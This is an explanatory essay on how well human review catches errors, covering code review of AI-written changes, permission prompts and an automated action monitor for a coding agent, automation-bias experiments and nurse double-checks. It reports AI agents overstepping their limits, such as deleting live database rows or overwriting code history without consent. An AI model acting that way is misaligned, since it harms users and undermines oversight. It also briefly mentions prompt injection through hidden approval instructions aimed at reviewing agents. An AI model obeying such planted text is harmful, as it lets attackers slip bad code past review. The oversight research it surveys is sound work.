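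Google is also testing a check in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a webcam, McNeal reported in July (*Google wants you to prove you're human*, 2026). People who can't do this get picture or audio puzzles instead, and a bot could presumably get those puzzles too.

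## Does human code review find defects?

Code reviewers have more information than fraud analysts or content moderators because they can read a whole change, run it and ask its author to explain it. They catch bugs, but most of their comments are about other things, and there is no reliable estimate of the share of bugs they catch. The lack of an estimate matters more now that AI writes and reviews much of the code that human reviewers see.

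### From inspections to pull requests

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a *pull request*, a proposal that shows which lines the change would add and remove. Automated tests run on it, and colleagues comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve it. Someone then merges the change into the main program. Many teams block merging until at least one person other than the author has approved. If a reviewer approves without commenting, the record doesn't show whether they read the change for an hour or only glanced at it.

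Early code review was much more elaborate than it is now. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described inspections with six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. According to Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* (2026), these inspections took up to 3% of a project's total effort. Today one or two people usually review a small change, separately and when it suits them. Monperrus also reports that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The two percentages have different bases, but they suggest that modern review still takes considerable time overall, even though the process for each change is lighter.

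Fagan's inspectors met to look for errors and then followed up on the repairs, so a team could count what they found. Today, a reviewer can approve a change without leaving any sign that anyone looked for errors.

### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013. Finding defects was a main reason for reviewing, but most comments were about style, small improvements and what the author had intended. In 2015, Czerwonka and colleagues published a two-page paper, also about Microsoft, whose title begins *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Monperrus, who summarizes both papers, takes "bugs" in the title to mean deep errors of logic. Czerwonka and colleagues thought review was useful mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

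More recent comments follow a similar pattern. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. When people reviewed human-written code, at least 49% of their comments proposed improvements such as a clearer structure, 31% were questions about the change, and at least 4% shared knowledge. That leaves at most 16% for defects, tests, social remarks and everything else.

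Reviewers can find many bugs even if only a small share of their comments point one out. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected known bugs from the history of popular open-source projects. They sampled 8,639 threads of review comments and used an AI model to identify 865, or one in ten, in which a reviewer pointed out a real bug that the code's author then fixed. If that rate held for all 472,039 threads that passed their first filters, reviewers found roughly one bug for every six pull requests that drew comments. The estimate is rough because the sample gave every project equal weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that reviews don't find bugs.

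It also measures what reviewers found rather than the share of bugs they caught, so it doesn't show how many they missed. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) gathered 187 reports of bugs in pull requests that had passed review, including one that the Kafka project had to fix with an urgent follow-up. Those reports can't show the share caught either, because there is no matching count of the bugs that reviewers did catch.

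Other researchers have compared how much review code receives with how many defects appear later. In 2014 McIntosh and colleagues examined three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) and found that parts of the software with more review coverage (the share of changes reviewed) tended to have fewer defects after release. Monperrus objects that disciplined teams may both review more and write better code, which would produce the correlation even if reviewers caught nothing. Conversely, a team that sends its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers will make review look less effective than it is.

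### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens when human review declines comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

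The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests in the earlier period and the corresponding 310 in the later one.

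| What people did | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without comment nearly tripled and the number they never reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. Pull requests that got a written review also took longer to merge. In 2026, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 before the surge.

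The available measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

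### Did the lost review matter?

One possible explanation is that human review had been adding little. Before the mandate, people approved half of all pull requests without comment and left another tenth unreviewed, so the company had less careful review to lose than its 89% coverage suggested. Still, reviewers in the open-source projects regularly found bugs, and there is no obvious reason this company's reviewers would have found almost none.

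Automated review may instead have caught the defects that people used to catch. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs that human reviewers had caught in open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, found 59% of them in its top five comments. A reviewer that good could have made up for much of the lost human attention, though probably not all of it. He and colleagues can't separate this explanation from the first, because automated review spread across the whole company at about the same time as human review declined. To do that, they would have needed some teams that lost human review without gaining automated review.

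The measures may also be too coarse to show the harm. Suppose reviewers who write comments catch a serious bug in one pull request out of 50. Written review fell by 18 percentage points, so an extra 0.36% of pull requests would carry a serious bug into the main program. If developers undid the change for a quarter of those bugs, the revert rate would rise by 0.09 percentage points. He and colleagues could not distinguish their estimated rise of 0.3 points after the mandate from zero, so they could not have detected a rise of 0.09. But the 246 developers who were active both before the mandate and in April 2026 opened about 12,000 pull requests that month, and 0.36% of them would be more than 40 extra serious bugs a month.

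The measure of later fixes is also incomplete, because it covers two weeks at most and misses repairs by anyone other than the author. Another of the study's findings is more worrying. At April 2026 usage levels, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs, but the data don't show which.

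The company's record is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but only weak evidence that human review had been useless. Automated reviewers probably caught some of the defects that people would otherwise have caught, and the measures could easily have missed the rest.

### How people review code written by AI

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% said they start with less trust in a pull request written by AI than in one written by a person. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block the AI's pull request, while 19% said they would block the person's.

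Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference to their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If these results hold in ordinary work, the growing size of AI-written changes is a bigger problem than any lack of suspicion toward AI-written code.

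People spend effort reviewing AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues found that review conversations ran 11.8% longer when a person reviewed an AI's code than when a person reviewed another person's. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of the same size and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. However, longer conversations don't necessarily mean people found more bugs. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the AI offered to open a follow-up pull request, and the reviewer spent much of a 16-turn conversation discovering that it couldn't open one.

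Public records also show a lot of AI-written code with no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61%, review by AI alone for 23%, and some human involvement for 16%. This may not mean that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of all AI-written pull requests, reviewed or not, and 31% of all human-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. These figures exclude silent approvals, so people may have read many of the 61% with no recorded review.

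Several of these studies are less independent than they look. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that much of the research uses one collection of pull requests, AIDev, yet reaches opposite conclusions about how large AI-written changes are, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review. The results depend on which agents and projects each team includes.

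### How well do automated reviewers do alone?

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, also used AIDev. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had. The researchers conclude that automated reviewers can't replace people, but merge rate is a poor measure of whether they can. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they want, and a reviewer who finds fatal bugs *should* lower the merge rate.

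Yang and colleagues measured detection directly with an open-source test containing 500 bugs that human reviewers caught before merging and 500 that people found afterward. AI reviewers examined each original change without being told that it contained a bug. The table shows the share of bugs they identified in their top five comments.

| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found after merging | All |
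|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% |

Opus 5, tested in July 2026, found 321 of the 500 bugs that human reviewers had missed and missed 102 of the 500 that they had caught. Together, Opus 5 and the human reviewers would have found 82% of the 1,000 bugs. The 50% catch rate that Yang and colleagues also report for people alone is just the share of bugs in the test that people had caught. People were better than the AI reviewers at spotting maintainability problems and worse at spotting severe bugs.

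These results are impressive, but the test doesn't measure how many of Opus 5's roughly six comments per review were wrong, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Detection was also up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from a large company's private code. The models could not have seen this code in training, and its bugs were less often visible in the changed lines.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three newer Claude models on a harder review task. The models reviewed 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every patch at several settings that control how much work it does before answering.

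| AI reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches about 9% of the time. The results are worse than those of Yang and colleagues partly because the tests had already removed the obvious errors. Also, 32 of the 55 "wrong" patches may be acceptable, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The study didn't have people review the same patches, and they might have done worse. Two of the three researchers work for a company that develops a tool with an AI review gate, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

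Giving a person a machine's review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. In the experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 practitioners carried out 72 reviews, some of them starting from an automatically generated one. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the generated reviews drew attention to a larger number of minor issues but didn't help people find additional serious ones or save time. The models used are now old, but current ones could direct attention in the same way.

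### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. He would keep it for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

His first claim is that AI agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. For defects, he relies on studies in which AI comments were about as good as people's, and on agents' success at fixing known bugs. Neither measures what share of defects agents catch in review, and he lists a proper comparison of agents and human reviewers as a question for future research. Yang and colleagues have since made part of that comparison. Their results support his claim for bugs that are visible in the changed lines, but much less for bugs that only someone who knows the project would recognize.

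He also proposes that agents spread knowledge by explaining code on demand, though he concedes that teams would lose informal conversations. Explanations on demand help people who know what to ask, but reviewers often learn about changes they would never have thought to ask about.

Monperrus's second claim is that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end, because review can't keep up and turns into rubber-stamping. The company that doubled its output is evidence that review can't keep up. For rubber-stamping, Monperrus cites the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which is too old to show how people review code from today's agents. The rise in silent approvals is better evidence, although nobody knows how carefully those reviewers read the code.

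In Monperrus's alternative, a separate agent reviews the code, and a person sees a summary and steps in only when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high. But the reviewing agent may be confidently wrong in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. No person would then review mistakes on which the models agree, as in the Korean hate-speech experiment. Monperrus acknowledges this problem and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before approval. If two agents each accepted 45% of wrong patches, both would accept about 20% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 45% if they made the same mistakes.

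The evidence so far suggests that different models miss many of the same bugs. When Yang and colleagues combined reviews from three models, they found only one to four percentage points more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol found alone, at more than three times the cost. In one case from the Selenium project, every model they compared approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both described it as working. A misleading description can fool people too, but people caught 102 bugs that Opus 5 missed, so their mistakes are at least partly different.

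Monperrus's third claim is that human review is no longer worth the effort. He gives figures for the effort, including the 10–15% of working hours, but none for how many bugs people catch that agents miss. He also overstates the agents' advantages by calling their reviews "instantaneous" and "deterministic". Opus 5 took almost ten minutes per review in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who note that agents' behavior varies from run to run.

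Whether human review is worth paying for depends on how often it finds a bug that the agent missed, and that number is missing. If a review costs $25 of a developer's time and one in 100 finds such a bug, each of those bugs costs $2,500 to find. A bank would pay that to avoid corrupting its customers' balances, but not to fix a misaligned button. Monperrus is therefore probably right about many routine changes, but his exception for risky ones may have to be wider than he suggests, particularly in private code, where agents do worse.

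Removing people also creates an opening for attackers. A malicious contributor can hide instructions to approve the change in a comment or other text that the reviewing agent reads. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

### Reasons to review that don't depend on catching bugs

Reviewers also help keep code maintainable. Zhong and colleagues compared files before and after projects adopted reviewers' suggestions, and found that suggestions from AI agents increased the code's size and complexity more than people's suggestions did. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and 16.6% of the agents', which may mean that people better understand what a project's developers want. This kind of review has to happen before merging, or soon after, because other developers will build on the merged code.

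Someone also has to decide whether a change belongs in the project, even if it has no bugs. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same team as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, common reasons for rejecting outside contributions include duplicating other work and not fitting the project's direction.

Accountability is a weaker reason to require a separate reviewer. Many projects want a person to answer for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that 74% of 118 popular GitHub projects with AI policies required human involvement. But the person who submits the change can fill that role. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' own survey wanted contributors to explain the code, show how they had checked it and stay responsible for it after merging. A colleague who approves the change without reading it is named in the record but doesn't understand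 the code.

Sharing knowledge doesn't require an approval step either. Colleagues can read a change the day after it merges, when nobody is waiting for them. But busy developers may stop reading each other's code if merging doesn't depend on it.

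## How often do people catch the mistakes of AI systems they supervise?

Code reviewers usually see an AI agent's work after it is finished. Many people also approve an agent's commands one at a time as it works, or check an AI system's grade or diagnosis before using it. In experiments where researchers knew which outputs were wrong, people caught between one in seven and just over half of the mistakes. The lowest rate came from people approving a long run of small, mostly harmless steps.

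### One dangerous command

Claude Code can delete files, change databases and send data over the internet. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. To test this safeguard, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

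The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

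In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. Someone who rejected 3% at random would also block 3% of the dangerous commands, so blocking 5% is not much better than guessing. The comparison is loose because the 3% and 5% figures come from different people.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits what psychologists have found about rare errors and long periods of monitoring. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

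Developers might catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own projects, where a bad command could destroy their work. They might also catch fewer, because nobody is evaluating them and real mistakes are often less obvious. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for longer without interruption. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

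The 89% should be read alongside a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a pull request without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's history.

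Users know what they meant, so they should be well placed to catch this kind of mistake. Some Anthropic employees did, and the company drew the 52 actions partly from sessions in which they had refused permission. Anthropic conceded that the automated check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### Approvals in real projects

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

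Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how readily the software flags each kind of session. For example, if it had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, 63 harmful sessions in each group would have produced these percentages.

By June, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created rules that let some commands run without manual approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Some of the harm in manual-approval sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. Such harm is a fair criticism of manual approval as people use it, but it is weak evidence of how well they spot a dangerous command when they see one.

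On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. This advice is compatible with the trial, because studying one important change is a different task from responding to the fiftieth prompt, as a tester did. But Anthropic hasn't published what share of mistakes that kind of review catches.

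### Following wrong answers

People also tend to accept wrong answers from an AI system they have chosen to consult. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

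Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants with the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People without it solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have reached it anyway. People who already knew the answer also had less reason to ask. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with access to it solved 31.5% of the puzzles, 14 percentage points fewer than those without it. If that whole loss came from the puzzles on which they consulted it, wrong advice lowered their success rate on those puzzles by about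 27 points. Nobody had asked participants to supervise the chatbot, so a professional reviewer might be more suspicious of it.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table covers the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Overruling a wrong answer from the chatbot counts as a hit, and overruling a right one counts as a false alarm.

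| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overruled | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers overruled | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

People with the bonus and feedback overruled more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become both more suspicious and better at telling the two apart. The experiment can't separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback. The feedback was also unusually informative because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone supervising a good AI system would mostly be told that its answers were right.

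Experienced professionals catch more AI mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss more than half. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%. All three groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

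Teaching doctors about AI may not protect them from its mistakes. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those who received deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

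None of these experiments shows whether people would have treated a human adviser differently. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The exercise deserved either 8 or 2, and a list marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The last two columns show how far the teachers' own grades were from the grade the exercise deserved.

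| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error for the harsh grade by 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and by 14% without that adjustment. The label had no detectable effect on the error for the lenient grade.

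The suggested grade seems to have influenced the teachers more than its source did. It was three points off, and their own grades were still off by about half that or more, even though they could have worked out the fair grade by simple counting. Some teachers may have disagreed about how to weigh the answers, but reviewers who start from someone else's number seem to stay close to it, whoever supplied it.

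The extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but nothing here suggests that familiarity with technology makes people better supervisors.

### More checking, more confidence

If people accept wrong answers because they don't check them, giving them time to check should help. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always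 right.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants answered 73–74% correctly, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

When GPT-4 was wrong, seeing its answer made participants more confident in it, and researching the question made them even more confident. Research raised their confidence less than when GPT-4 was right, so it had some value. But many participants treated finding no evidence against the answer as evidence for it. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so it had to be correct. A non-expert who doesn't know what contrary evidence would look like can easily search for 20 minutes without finding any.

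Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer, but the questions didn't improve their accuracy. Experts thought only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help and recruited people without relevant expertise, so specialists might do much better.

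People who supervise agents can also be confident for poor reasons. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the 36 participants were often highly confident when they missed a hidden defect. Some had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed it, much as running a new tool once on an ordinary file doesn't show whether it will crash on an empty one. Others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it.

Presenting an agent's work more clearly has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read its log of steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organization that asked its reviewers whether they liked the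 new display could easily mistake their confidence for better detection.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

A supervisor who catches some mistakes can still make the results worse by overruling correct answers. Suppose every overruled answer switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Supervision then improves accuracy only if

base rate × hit rate > (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

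which means that the base rate, here the share of AI answers that are wrong, has to exceed

false alarm rate ÷ (hit rate + false alarm rate)

For Shaw and Nave's participants without a bonus or feedback, the break-even error rate is 12.4 ÷ 32.4, or 38%. For those with both, it is 16%, so people who performed like them would reduce the accuracy of any AI system that was wrong less than 16% of the time. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for dangerous commands. Refusing a harmless command usually causes a delay of seconds, while approving a bad one could destroy a company's database.

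This arithmetic helps explain a pattern in earlier research. Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

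Emanuel and three co-authors applied this argument to medicine in JAMA, according to Medical Economics. They expect that where AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct it will probably do more harm than good. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* shows that doctors may gain little even from good advice. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

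In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on the factual questions, participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and did worse the longer they talked to it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

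A person supervising an AI can do better than either would alone by answering the questions they know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose a test has two possible answers to each question. A person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. An AI gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 40% + 60% × 75%, or 85%. The person corrects the AI only on questions they already know, so the advantage disappears once the AI gets those questions right too.

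Knowledge that the AI can't get should stay useful for longer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though a radiologist and an AI can misread the same x-ray in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

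In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. The results measure overall accuracy, not how many AI errors people caught, but they do support giving reviewers information that the AI lacks, such as what a fraud analyst learns by calling the customer.

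### Larger decisions and earlier judgments

The way a tool divides up an agent's work also seems to affect how closely people review that work. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted.

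This is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show how many bad ones they catch. Someone may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another design. A sensible-looking plan can also lead to a harmful command that wasn't in it. A proper comparison would require planting the same error in a plan for some users and in a single command for others.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people oversee agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens, or reviewing the result afterward. How closely they look depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they have. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. They recommend letting users rule out an entire approach instead of refusing one action after another.

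Software can also reduce the number of prompts by referring only doubtful actions to the user. In the materials for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), seven of 18 actions went beyond the task the user had assigned. An AI reviewer allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven bad ones. This raised the share of bad actions in the user's queue from 39% to 70%, which should make them easier to find. In ordinary work, the AI reviewer would sometimes allow a bad action, and the user would never see it.

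People might show less automation bias if they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but experiments so far give little support for this. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues all made an estimate first and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The study had no group that skipped the first estimate, so that step may have helped a little.

Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) describes a randomized trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%, the physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

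In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians had to disagree with it to answer correctly. They did this more than half the time, a much better rate than the Claude Code testers', though we would need to know how many answers they could choose from to judge that result. Few of them noticed that the system had failed, even though they rejected so many of its individual answers.

Physicians who recorded their own view first were right 52% of the time in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last block, so a physician's first impression may have been unusually unreliable. If that explains the result, judging first could still help people who can do the task well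 without the AI, but would do little for others.

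## Why do organizations keep checks that find nothing?

Organizations can keep a check for decades without good evidence that it catches errors. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The practice goes back to the 1960s, and researchers still disagree about whether the second nurse prevents mistakes. Such checks survive for some poor reasons, like a manager's fear of blame, and some sound ones, like the errors or abuse they may deter.

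### Two nurses for one dose

In an *independent double-check*, two nurses separately check details such as the drug, dose and patient, each without knowing what the other found. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, perhaps by reading the dose aloud. The second nurse is then more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses checked 92.5% of these together (a primed check) and only 1% independently. The table compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check.

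| Double-check | Doses | Share double-checked | Difference in odds of an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 3,563 | 93.5% | −11% | −35% to +21% |
| Optional | 1,577 | 26% | −29% | −46% to −5% |

The data are too imprecise to support Westbrook and colleagues' conclusion that primed checks brought no benefit where policy required them. Only 231 of the doses that required double-checking went without a full double-check, and the confidence interval for the comparison includes the 29% reduction found for optional checks. Nurses may well pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, but this study can't establish that.

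Earlier research doesn't settle the matter either. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. They report that one of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

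The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, reads the same studies differently. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, ISMP counts both good studies of effectiveness as favorable and says that all seven studies that compared errors with and without a double-check found fewer with one. One of the two good studies was a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, in which double-checking caught more errors than single-checking but still missed many. ISMP recommends independent checks for only a few of the most dangerous drugs and tasks, and doesn't defend the practice as most hospitals know it.

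Even a check that works may prevent few errors for the time it takes. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. That is one fewer error per 1,160 doses. Westbrook and colleagues measured 6.4 minutes per double-check, so at that rate preventing one error would take about 124 hours.

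Westbrook (2026) estimates in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that second checks in one children's hospital take about 300 nursing hours a day and cost about A$4.5 million a year, or A$41 an hour. At that rate, preventing one error would cost roughly A$5,000. That is a low price for preventing a fatal overdose of chemotherapy but a high one for preventing a vitamin from being given an hour late.

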